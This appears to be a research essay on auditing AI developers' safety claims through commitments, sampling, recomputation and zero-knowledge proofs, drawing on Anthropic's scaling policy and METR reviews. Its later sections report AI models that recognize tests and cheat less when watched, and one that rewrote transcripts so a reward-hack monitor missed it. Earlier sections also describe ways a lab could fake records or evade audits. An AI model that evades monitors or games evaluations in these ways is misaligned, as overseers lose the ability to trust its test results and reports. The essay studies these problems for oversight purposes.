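A lab can instead use software whose results never depend on the batch size. An earlier version of this approach made models about 20% slower, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its V4 models. Such software makes it easier to repeat a computation, but the rounding no longer gives any clue about undeclared requests. An auditor who mainly wants to find hidden work may therefore prefer software whose results do depend on the batch size, with the batch size recorded.

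These results weaken the objection much more for answering queries than for training. Cankaya did not test training, which uses more operations whose order can vary. Software that runs these operations in a fixed order also exists, and Cankaya says developers of leading models already prefer it because it makes training more stable. But a large data center would have to track every component, and Cankaya found that one major software update changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5%. Keeping exact records through years of such updates may be harder than producing them once in an experiment.

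### When an alarm could be a bug

The three computers in the sealed environment help separate faults in the checking equipment from faults in the lab's records. If they disagree, nothing leaves the environment and an investigation begins. If all three agree that the lab's record is wrong, a fault in a single machine cannot explain the result. But the record could still be wrong for an innocent reason, such as a stray error in the lab's computer memory or a software version recorded incorrectly.

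This weakens deterrence, because a covert adversary has less to fear if it can blame a malfunction. Suppose the lab that would gain $20 million by cheating faces an audit with a 95% chance of raising an alarm. If every alarm leads to a penalty, a loss of about $1 million is enough to deter the lab. If the auditor dismisses four out of five alarms as bugs, the chance of a penalty falls to 19%, and the loss has to be about $85 million to deter it.

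A low false-alarm rate therefore makes falsified records much easier to detect. Suppose an auditor repeats 3,000 records a day and 0.1% of honest records fail, which produces an average of three false alarms a day. If the lab also falsifies 0.1% of its records, the average rises to six, but an honest lab would have six or more alarms on about one day in twelve. Over a month, the difference between 90 and 180 alarms would be obvious if the auditor knows the normal rate and it stays constant. If exact repetition reduced the false-alarm rate to one in ten million, an honest lab would have an alarm about once every nine years, and the auditor could investigate every one.

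Exact repetition can achieve this only for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a certain model produced a certain text. Cankaya also wants AI programs in the sealed environment to judge whether customers used a model for something forbidden, like a covert propaganda campaign. These programs will wrongly flag some honest users even when the arithmetic is exact, so a lab will find it much easier to dismiss their alarms as errors.

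The PCAOB standard for company audits treats wrongly rejecting correct accounts as a problem of efficiency, because further work would ordinarily lead the auditor to the right conclusion. Between rival governments, the same mistake could end an agreement before anyone had done the further work. Cankaya cites the confident but mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous evidence.

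Cankaya proposes testing the system first to learn which false alarms it produces, and agreeing in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends with a finding of either error or malice. That seems necessary, but the draft does not specify the details. A reasonable start would be to repeat the computation on different hardware and then open more records from the same servers and hours. A stray memory error should affect very few of them, while a wrongly recorded software version should affect many in the same way, and those mismatches should disappear once the lab corrects the entry.

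## What does a zero-knowledge proof add, and what does it cost?

Anyone who repeats a lab's computation needs the lab's weights and data, even if these never leave a sealed room. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this need by showing that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

Suppose the auditor challenges transcript 4,417, in which the model refused a dangerous request. The lab can open the transcript and let the auditor read it. It can let somebody run the committed model on the same prompt and compare the answers. Or it can prove, without showing anyone the weights, that the committed model gives this answer to this prompt.

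| Answer to the challenge | What it exposes | Whom the public has to trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the record | The record, to the auditor | The auditor who reads it | Almost nothing |
| Let someone recompute | The weights and data, to whoever does the work | That person, to report honestly and keep the secrets | As much as the original computation, for the part repeated |
| Prove the result | The statement, and often the model's architecture | The designers of the proof system and its software | Dozens of times the original computation, or far more |

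Recomputing requires the most trust in people. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) argues that a company and its users often have nobody they both trust to do it. The paper also considers multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without seeing each other's data. By its rough estimate, training even an eight-layer image network this way could require sending 5 petabytes between the parties and cost $450,000 in network charges.

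Opening a commitment is so fast that some designs open parts of the computation itself. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares the two approaches on Llama-2-7B. A full proof of one run took 388 seconds with zkLLM, an earlier proof system. Committing to all the model's internal values took 5.8 milliseconds, and opening one of them took far less time. But the openings reveal some of those values. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, methods of this kind can also expose a substituted model but do not yet stop a provider from making up the whole record.

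With a zero-knowledge proof, nobody has to trust a person who has seen the secrets, but the software still has to be sound. Google's proof about its quantum algorithm failed because its software was unsound. Some proof systems also need public parameters, and whoever generates them could keep a secret that can be used to forge proofs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues can use parameters to which more than 75 parties contributed, and one honest contributor is enough to prevent this kind of forgery.

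### Twenty tosses of a coin

In a small example, a lab wants to prove to an auditor that it knows a secret number *s* without revealing it. All arithmetic is modulo 77, so only the remainder after division by 77 counts. The secret is *s* = 10, and the lab has published its square, *v* = 23, which is the remainder when 100 is divided by 77. (Real systems use a modulus hundreds of digits long, for which nobody knows a practical way to get from *v* back to *s*.) The lab and the auditor then repeat the following round.

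1. The lab picks a new random number *r*, say 4, and sends its square, *x* = 16. This is its commitment.
2. The auditor tosses a coin. This is the challenge.
3. On heads, the lab reveals *r*, and the auditor checks that *r*² = *x*. On tails, the lab reveals *y* = *r* × *s* = 40, and the auditor checks that *y*² = *x* × *v*. Here 40² is 1,600 and 16 × 23 is 368, and both leave a remainder of 60.

A lab that doesn't know the secret can prepare for one side of the coin. For heads, it squares a number it knows. For tails, it picks *y* first and works out an *x* that fits. It can't prepare for both, because dividing the answer for tails by the answer for heads would give it a square root of *v*, which it doesn't have. So it fails each round at least half the time, and its chance of passing *k* rounds is at most 1/2ᵏ. After ten rounds that is one in 1,024, and after twenty about one in a million.

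The auditor learns nothing about *s* because heads reveals only a random number, and tails reveals only *s* multiplied by a random number. The auditor could even have written a convincing record of the exchange alone, by deciding each toss first and then choosing *x* to fit. This is a problem for a public audit, because the person who tossed the coin can trust the record, but an outsider can't tell it from one that the lab and the auditor invented together.

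Proofs about a model follow the same pattern on a much larger scale. The lab writes every step of the calculation as equations between whole numbers and commits to all the intermediate values, and random challenges then test the equations together. Take a division whose result the model has to round, such as 17/5. To prove that *b* is *a*/*c* rounded to the nearest whole number, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues require a whole number *t* such that

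2*a* + *c* = 2*cb* + *t*, with 0 ≤ *t* < 2*c*

For *a* = 17, *c* = 5 and *b* = 3, this gives 39 = 30 + 9, so *t* is 9 and the check passes. If the lab claimed that *b* was 4, *t* would have to be −1, which is out of range. Rounding down every time is easier to prove, but it cut the accuracy of one small image model from 70.4% to 59.1%.

The example needs many rounds because a coin has only two sides. Modern systems instead draw each challenge from an enormous range of numbers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the chance that a lucky challenge lets a false claim pass at about 2⁻¹⁰³ in a proof system for language models.

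### A hash in place of the auditor

The Fiat–Shamir transformation removes the auditor from the exchange. The lab prepares the commitments for all twenty rounds at once, hashes them together with the statement, and takes the coin tosses from the hash. It can't choose the tosses, because changing any commitment changes the hash. Anyone can check the resulting file at any time, so an outsider no longer needs to have witnessed the tosses.

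But a cheating lab, which would get only one try at twenty tosses with a live auditor, can use the hash to try repeatedly in private. It can keep preparing new commitments until the tosses happen to suit it, which takes about a million tries and very little time on a computer. The remedy is to use more tosses. With 128, the lab would need about 2¹²⁸ tries, too many to be feasible. Solberg's system also makes the prover solve a puzzle for each try, which takes about a billion attempts. The figure of 2⁻¹⁰³ already takes this puzzle into account.

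A hash of the lab's own commitments can supply the challenges inside a proof, but it should not decide which records the lab has to prove something about. A cheat is far more likely to escape a sample than to pass a false proof, so it could keep redrawing the sample until it escaped. Lim and Yong, whose provider proves only some stages of a model's computation, measured how quickly this could be done. For the small model GPT-2, one attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. If each sample had a 99.9% chance of exposing the cheat, a thousand attempts would usually be enough, and would take 12.5 seconds. To prevent this, Lim and Yong propose registering one commitment per request before any challenge exists, and taking the challenge from the auditor or a randomness beacon.

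The hash must also be as unpredictable as a coin toss. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, note that the security proofs treat it as an ideal random function, and that cryptographers only assume the result carries over to real hash functions. This assumption can fail. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, showed that some proof systems built this way, including a widely studied kind used in practice, can accept false statements whichever hash function they use. Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, extended the result to systems that turn a program into the statement to be proved. The paper's repair is to derive the first challenge from a hash of the finished statement instead of a hash of the program that generates it, so that the prover has to fix exactly what it is proving before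 it learns any challenge.

People disagree about how much this matters in practice. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the 2025 result exciting in theory but expects no real attacks from it, because the attack still requires contrived circumstances. In Fenzi's version, the cheater has to control the program. An auditor who writes the program, or at least finalizes it before the lab commits, removes much of the opportunity to cheat this way.

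### ZKAudit

Kroll proposed using zero-knowledge proofs for audits in a 2015 doctoral thesis, *Accountable Algorithms*, which shares its title with the later article. ZKAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, was the first to make them work for training realistic neural networks.

1. The company commits to every item of training data and publishes the commitments in sorted order.
2. A public source of random numbers fixes the order in which training uses the items.
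3. The company trains the model and proves every training step, one batch at a time.
4. It publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. Later, someone proposes an audit function, which can be any calculation on the data and weights. The company publishes the result with a proof that it used the same data and weights as before.

In ZKAudit, every training step has a proof, so no steps go unchecked as they do when an auditor repeats only a few segments of training. The proofs show that the final weights were computed from a random or public starting model using only the committed items, so a hidden book can't have affected the weights.

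An audit can also detect slightly altered copies, as when a company proves in a copyright audit that no training image is too similar to the rights holder's image. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues ran this audit on 1,020 flower photographs for $108, or about 10 cents per image. They also audited a film recommendation system to check whether it was suppressing a particular film. Estimating the film's rank to within 5 percentage points took 600 samples and cost 42 cents, while estimating it to within one point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. By the formula for fresh test questions, those sample sizes correspond to 90% confidence. The most expensive audit examined how the recommendations would have differed under other training conditions. It required proving the training twice and cost $8,456.

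These prices were low because the models were tiny. For an image network with 3.5 million weights, proving one training step on a single picture took between 48 seconds and five and a half minutes, depending on arithmetic precision. Checking the proof took 10 milliseconds. The cheapest full proof that kept a model within one percentage point of its normal accuracy cost $282 and covered only the fine-tuning of an existing model. ZKAudit hides the weights and the data but reveals the architecture, which a leading lab might also want to keep secret.

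### Larger models, narrower claims

Proofs now work for models thousands of times larger, mainly because they prove less. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a model's test score instead of its training steps. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts a certain kind of text, and a range of acceptable scores. The auditor picks the texts only after the lab has committed to its weights, and the lab then proves what the committed model scores on them. Luck and colleagues recommend this order for audits with fresh test data.

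The computation required no longer depends on how long the training took. Liang and colleagues report that a proof for 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion weights. Checking it takes less than half a second. At 131 seconds per text, proving the scores on 738 short test texts would keep one chip busy for about 27 hours. The researchers got these proving times by timing the main operations separately on arrays of made-up numbers with the right dimensions and adding up the results. They did not time a complete proof of a real model.

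zkLLMPoT proves how well a model predicts fresh text, not how the lab trained it, despite the "proof of training" in its name. A lab that says it trained on medical literature can show that its model predicts fresh medical texts well, which is some evidence for the claim. It can't use the same proof to show that it used no stolen patient records. For a safety claim about how the model behaves, a proof of prediction may be all the auditor needs.

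Solberg measured complete proofs of real models with Sable, which proves that a committed model produced a whole reply, including the choice of each token and the decision to stop. For a model with 32 billion weights and 4,096 tokens, the proof took 92.5 seconds on one chip and would cost about 6.4 cents. Proving 738 such replies would cost about $47. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens, so rerunning all 738 replies without proofs would cost about a dollar. The price of a proof is therefore no longer a serious objection for a test of this size.

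Sable's main drawback is that its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide the weights. It has proved runs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights but uses only about 16 billion of them for any one token. By default, each proof covers only the most likely next token after 1,024 others. FlashProve's commitment to the weights can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial services, removes this limit by using fresh random numbers in each proof to hide every value that depends on the weights.

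| System | What it proves | Weights in the model | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit (2024) | One training step on one image | 3.5 million | Up to 328 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | The score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds, added up from parts | Yes |
| Lim and Yong (2026) | 5 of the 163 stages of one run | 70 billion | 1,259 seconds | No |
| Sable (2026) | A whole reply, 4,096 tokens in all | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds | No |
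| FlashProve (2026) | The next token after 1,024 others | 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 | Yes |

In the 70-billion-weight run, Lim and Yong combined sampling with proof. They always prove the stages at the two ends, which connect the prompt and the answer to the rest. They chose three of the other 161 stages at random to prove, so if exactly one of those 161 was false, they had a 1.9% chance of selecting it. It would take 160 independent audits of the same fault to have a 95% chance of selecting it at least once.

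Another limitation of all the language-model systems in the table is that they prove computations by a whole-number version of the model, which doesn't always behave like the original. Sable's version of the 32-billion-weight model picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and Lim and Yong's version of a smaller model does so at about 85%. For FlashProve, the figure is 91% to 93%. A different token isn't necessarily worse, and on two standard tests Sable's versions of two newer models stayed within two percentage points of the originals. But if the lab sells the original, the proof doesn't cover the model that customers use, so the lab would have to test and serve the whole-number version.

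### How far away is a frontier training run?

If proofs of training had the same relative cost as Sable's proofs of replies, proving every step of a $100 million training run would cost $4 billion to $5 billion. This estimate is optimistic, because training involves more operations than generating replies, and they are harder to prove. Kaizen, an earlier system that proves training steps, needs about 15 minutes per step for a network with 10 million weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, but only for training a small add-on to a model whose own weights stay fixed. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take roughly two to four days.

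Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite an earlier estimate that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, so a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. They argue that this estimate applies only if the lab proves everything. In their design, the chips publish Merkle roots of selected intermediate values throughout the run, and devices outside the lab's control hash the traffic between servers. An auditor freezes this record, then picks a training step and some entries in it at random. The lab reruns the step from saved weights and proves in zero knowledge that the chosen entries match the record and follow from correct arithmetic.

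By the usual sampling formula, a sample of 4,605 entries has a probability of 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰, of missing a fault that affects 1% of all entries. But if the fault affects one entry in a million, the same sample finds it less than 0.5% of the time. Unlike most earlier systems, this one would check the floating-point arithmetic that the chips perform, so it would not need a separate whole-number version of the model.

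Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2% to 10% to the lab's training costs. Most of that comes from forcing the chips to add numbers in a fixed order, which slowed a 7-billion-weight model on eight chips by 1.6% to 8.2%. The total for a frontier run is an extrapolation, and nobody has built the system. The researchers think a working demonstration is possible within about 36 months, and they list 13 open problems. The riskiest is a proof of backpropagation, the part of training that works out how each weight should change. They write that nobody has demonstrated one for a million weights or more, presumably meaning with the arithmetic that real chips use, since Kaizen has proved steps for 10 million.

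The design leaves out reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centers, and models like Llama 4 Maverick that use only some of their weights for each token. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues treat these as later extensions. Leading labs commonly use all three, so even a successful demonstration in 2029 would cover only part of how they make a model. Until then, an auditor who wants to check the training itself must have parts of it repeated.

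### Deposits instead of proofs

OVIG, the system by Su and colleagues that compares gradients after repeating random segments of fine-tuning, uses the less demanding method and adds a financial penalty. Before the random draw, the provider must commit to its checkpoints and pay a deposit. The provider receives its fee and gets the deposit back if every repeated segment passes, but loses the fee and some or all of the deposit if any segment fails.

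Besides the targeted manipulation described earlier, Su and colleagues tested four shortcuts a provider might take: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, calculating at lower precision and altering the input data. OVIG detected all four in every segment it repeated. When the committee repeats 5% of the segments, the overhead is about 14%, whereas Sable's ratio would imply 4,000% or more for a full proof.

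To make cheating unprofitable, the loss *L* from the deposit has to satisfy

*L* > [*S* + (1 − *P*)*G*] / (*P* − *η*) − *F*

Here *S* is what the provider saves by cheating, *G* is anything else it gains if the cheating goes undetected, *P* is the chance of detection, *η* is the chance that an honest provider fails by accident, and *F* is the fee. For a small fine-tuning job, Su and colleagues calculate a deposit of $2,436 if the committee repeats 1% of the segments, $493 for 5% and $256 for 10%.

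False alarms become expensive for a lab with more at stake. The lab that would gain $20 million by cheating needs a penalty of $380 million if the audit detects cheating 5% of the time. If the audit also fails honest labs 0.5% of the time, the cautious figure Su and colleagues use, the penalty has to rise to $422 million (leaving out the fee and any savings). An honest lab would then lose an average of $2.1 million per audit. It would reasonably refuse those terms, or insist on an appeal before it lost anything.

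OVIG also depends on an honest majority. If three of the five committee members collude with the provider, they can accept anything. If each member independently had a 10% chance of being corrupt, a corrupt majority would occur less than 1% of the time. But a company with hundreds of millions of dollars at risk could try to bribe three members, and then their chances of being corrupt would not be independent. A zero-knowledge proof has no committee to bribe. It also keeps the data private, whereas OVIG's committee sees everything it needs to repeat the training. OVIG therefore suits a customer who hires a company to fine-tune an open model on data that is not secret. A leading lab would have to bring the committee into a sealed environment like Cankaya's.

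### True statements about false data

A zero-knowledge proof, however strong, is only about what the lab committed to. A lab that never ran its 10,000 safety tests could write 10,000 transcripts of polite refusals, commit to them, and produce a valid zero-knowledge proof that every one contains a refusal. A proof can be worse than an opening in this respect, because someone who reads 100 of the transcripts might notice that they all sound alike or that the dates make no sense, while a proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to check.

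Proving that the committed model wrote the answers would expose this fraud, but the lab could still cheat at an earlier step. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say that ZKAudit does not protect against poisoned data, meaning training items manipulated to change the model's behavior. The proof would show that the lab trained on exactly those items. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a trainer who makes all the commitments could invent a consistent record of "phantom computations", so their design needs devices that observe the network from outside. Data from an outside source can also be false. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* gives the example of a program that fetches a weather report. Cryptography can show that the report came from a certain website, but not that it rained in New York.

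Records are harder to fake if someone other than the lab holds part of them. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a trusted auditor with full access can be misled if the parties change their data after using it but before handing it over. In the paper's system, Arc, each customer gets a short cryptographic receipt that ties an answer to the model and training data used to produce it. If the customer later asks for an audit, the company has to use the same model and data or the receipt won't match. A lab's internal safety tests have no customer, but an outside evaluator who supplies the questions could keep the receipts.

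## Which alignment claims can a lab commit to, and which not?

Many of the claims people care about most concern things that no record contains. For example, "the model does not deceive people" is about how a model would behave, and "we will pause if it becomes too dangerous" is about a lab's future actions. The table compares ten safety claims a lab might make. It assumes a sound procedure, in which the lab commits before the challenge, gets only one draw and fails if it cannot open an item.

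| Claim | What the lab commits to | Challenge | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We tested these weights | The weights, settings and test transcripts | Rerun random transcripts | These weights gave these answers | Whether customers get the same weights |
| We set the pass mark first | The test protocol | Open the protocol and compare it with the result | The pass mark is older than the score | Whether the mark is strict enough |
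| Graders did not see the model's reasoning | Every training episode, with the graders' inputs | Open random episodes | A limit on how often graders saw it | Whether the reasoning is honest |
| We did not train on this data | The training transcript | Prove that the file is not on the list, and repeat random segments | The exact file is not on the list, and the repeated segments match it | Altered copies, and small additions in other segments |
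| We logged all serious incidents | The incident log, and records of everything the model did | Look for unlogged incidents in random stretches of activity | A limit on how often the log omits one | Activity that nobody recorded |
| The model almost never explains how to make a nerve agent | All conversations | Open random conversations | A limit on the rate | A few disastrous answers among millions |
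| The model has not crossed our danger threshold | The threshold, the measurements and the argument | Ask experts to judge the evidence | The evidence is genuine and these experts agree | Whether other experts would agree |
| The model does not deceive people | The weights | Put the model in new situations | It deceived nobody in those situations | What it does when it sees no sign of a test |
| Our safeguards will stay in place | A running record of their settings | Open the settings for random later moments | They were on at those moments | What happens after the last check |
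| We will pause at the threshold | The text of the promise | None until a model reaches the threshold | The lab made this promise in these words | Whether it will keep it |

### Files, omissions and rare events

A lab can most easily support claims about files it already has. The auditor can rerun a transcript or compare two dates without forming an opinion. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and listed a few lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, which anyone with timestamped results could have noticed. Some evaluations had also left out basic techniques for getting a model to do its best, such as taking the best of several attempts. Somebody who knows how to test models had to look at how Anthropic ran the tests to notice that.

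When a lab claims that something never happened, an auditor needs a complete log to check the claim, and cannot confirm from the lab's own records alone that the log is complete. For a claim about incidents, the log would have to cover everything the lab's models and staff did that could have gone wrong. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a plan to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and to have AI search them for problems. An auditor could sample random stretches of such logs and check whether the incident list includes every serious incident in them.

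The auditor can also start from incidents that came to light in some other way, such as through a customer's complaint or an employee's report. If the auditor picks 20 of these at random and all 20 are on the incident list, the auditor can be 95% confident that the list contains at least 86% of incidents of this sort. The test gives little evidence about whether the list includes incidents that only the lab could have noticed.

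The claim about excluded data is also negative, and even if it is true, it does not prove that the model is aligned. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

Sampling is also impractical for claims about rare events. To support a claim that fewer than one conversation in a million contains instructions for making a nerve agent, an auditor would have to read about three million conversations and find none that did. The lab would do better to claim that an automatic monitor reads every conversation and catches at least 95% of those containing such instructions. The auditor could then plant 59 known examples in the traffic, and if the monitor caught them all, the auditor could be 95% confident in that catch rate. But real cases may be harder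 to spot than planted ones. Anthropic's monitor for reward hacks did much worse once a model had rewritten the transcripts to avoid detection.

### Who decides what an opened record means?

Experts can look at the same genuine evidence and disagree about whether a lab has passed. This happened in 2026 with the threshold in Anthropic's RSP for models that speed up AI research. The February version set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Readers pointed out that this could refer to what AI systems can do or to how productive researchers are. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant what AI systems can do.

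Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, stated that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of progress because of AI. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen a great deal of unpublished data. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review, used public material in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That same week, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

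Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that METR estimated the acceleration at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. He objects to Anthropic's decision that its newest model had not crossed the line. People can disagree in good faith when the estimate is so close to 2 and the range is so wide.

Committing to the evidence beforehand would not have settled this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. The public is in a worse position, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

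An earlier dispute shows the same limit. METR (2026) found Anthropic's February argument about automated research inadequate partly because it relied on a survey about how people used the company's models. METR objected to the number of responses, the framing of the survey and the level of detail in the questions. If Anthropic had committed to every response and opened them all, METR could have confirmed that they were genuine, but its objections would have been just as strong.

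A lab can at least commit to its decision rule before it sees the results. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 falls short of the higher threshold for biological weapons, but asks what result would have put it over. In one exercise, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Anthropic did not commit to a number beforehand, so readers cannot tell whether 30 days would have crossed the threshold.

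Anthropic's experience with rules of this kind was discouraging. Anthropic (2026), explaining the changes to its policy, wrote that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

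This is a good reason not to fix every test years in advance, but a weaker reason for leaving open who will judge the results. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organization GovAI, describes why a lab is a poor judge of its own thresholds. Under the old policy, crossing one of the higher thresholds would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting auditors choose their own measures and criteria instead of only confirming results on the company's.

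Two reviewers could also grade the same opened transcripts separately, and the auditor could publish how often their grades differ. If they differ often, the auditor could not distinguish a small failure rate from none, and a lab could pass because the reviewers disagree about what counts as a failure.

### Promises

An auditor can check a promise's date and wording immediately, but has no evidence of compliance to sample until the promise comes due.

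From 2023, Anthropic presented its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a public promise not to train or release a potentially catastrophic model until its safeguards were adequate. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind, but Williams and Freund point out that the policy always had an exception. In the first version, the exception applied only in an extreme emergency. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures.

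On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause development unilaterally. It mainly argued that if one developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay development if needed in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risks are contained. Anthropic adds that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

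Random checks of Anthropic's records could not have predicted this change. By the company's account, it changed the policy before its models reached the higher levels where the old safeguards would have been hardest to meet, so an auditor would have found no failure before the change and had no promise to check afterwards. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such promise by a lab worthless. Williams and Freund are more forgiving. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they would rather the company be honest about that than make a promise it would not keep.

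Then, on November 30, Anthropic announced a pause that no promise had required. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new models. An auditor could confirm a pause in releases by public observation, but could confirm a pause in training only with records of what the company's chips were doing.

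A promise is much easier to check if it includes a date and a measurement. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. If the company commits to its logs of internal use, an auditor could compare the date the model was ready with the date it was first used for that work, though someone would still have to decide which models are significantly more powerful. By contrast, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. Amodei is the company's CEO and may well mean it, but an auditor cannot inspect the company's beliefs the way they could inspect its logs.

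Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal Anthropic set in February 2026, which was to build, by January 1, 2027, an internal system that would find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. Anthropic declared the goal complete on October 6, after comparing the system with bounties it had run from April to September. Because the page preserves the original wording, readers can see that Anthropic did not relax the goal afterwards, but they still depend on Anthropic's own judgment that the system's findings were more substantial than the participants'. If Anthropic had committed to both sets of findings, outside experts could grade a random sample without knowing which set each finding came from.

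For public promises like these, a hash adds little to a dated web page and a list of changes. Anthropic had revised its policy four more times by July 8, and each version is in its change log. A hash is more useful for promises about safeguards, because the settings are usually secret. In its RSP, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its current protections against chemical and biological weapons, which include filters and access controls. It also promises either to keep the safeguards described in its risk reports or to report significant changes to them.

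To check a promise like this, the lab could commit to its settings continuously, and a randomness beacon could pick one moment each day for the auditor to examine. If the lab turned a filter off for three whole days, the auditor would certainly detect it. If the lab turned it off for one hour on each of 72 days, the auditor would still have a 95% chance of detecting it at least once. The record would also have to cover internal traffic, because that is where Anthropic's filters were off for contractors.

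Passing such a check does not show that a lab would pass it later. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings include the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when one no longer holds. A finding about safeguards, for example, could expire when the lab changes its filter or releases a new model.

### A model that recognizes the test

The claim that a model does not deceive people is the hardest to audit, because it covers what the model tends to do across situations, including ones that have not happened yet. The lab can commit to the model's weights, which largely determine how it responds to any input, but those weights may make it behave well only when the input looks like a test. Committing first doesn't prevent this, because it only stops the lab from seeing the questions before the weights are fixed. The model still reads each question before answering and may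 recognize it as a test.

Recent models often recognize when they are being tested. Anthropic used tools that read Mythos 5.2's internal states and judged that, in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figures for three slightly older models were 32% to 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes these numbers and complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how recognizing a test changes the model's behavior.

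The numbers are much lower when researchers count how often a model writes that it suspects it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a figure of roughly 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that such counts are a lower bound, because a model may recognize a test without writing that it has. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes did this.

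The evidence on how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior is mixed. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's rate (53% instead of 57%). The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise did. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), earlier experiments that raised or lowered a model's awareness of tests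 changed its behavior by different amounts and in different directions.

Some test results are still useful, but an auditor cannot assume that test awareness has a small effect on a model just because it had a small effect on the previous one. Days before Fable 5.2 came out, peralice reported that models often kept cheating even when it was obvious that they were being tested. In at least one case, an outside evaluator refused to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

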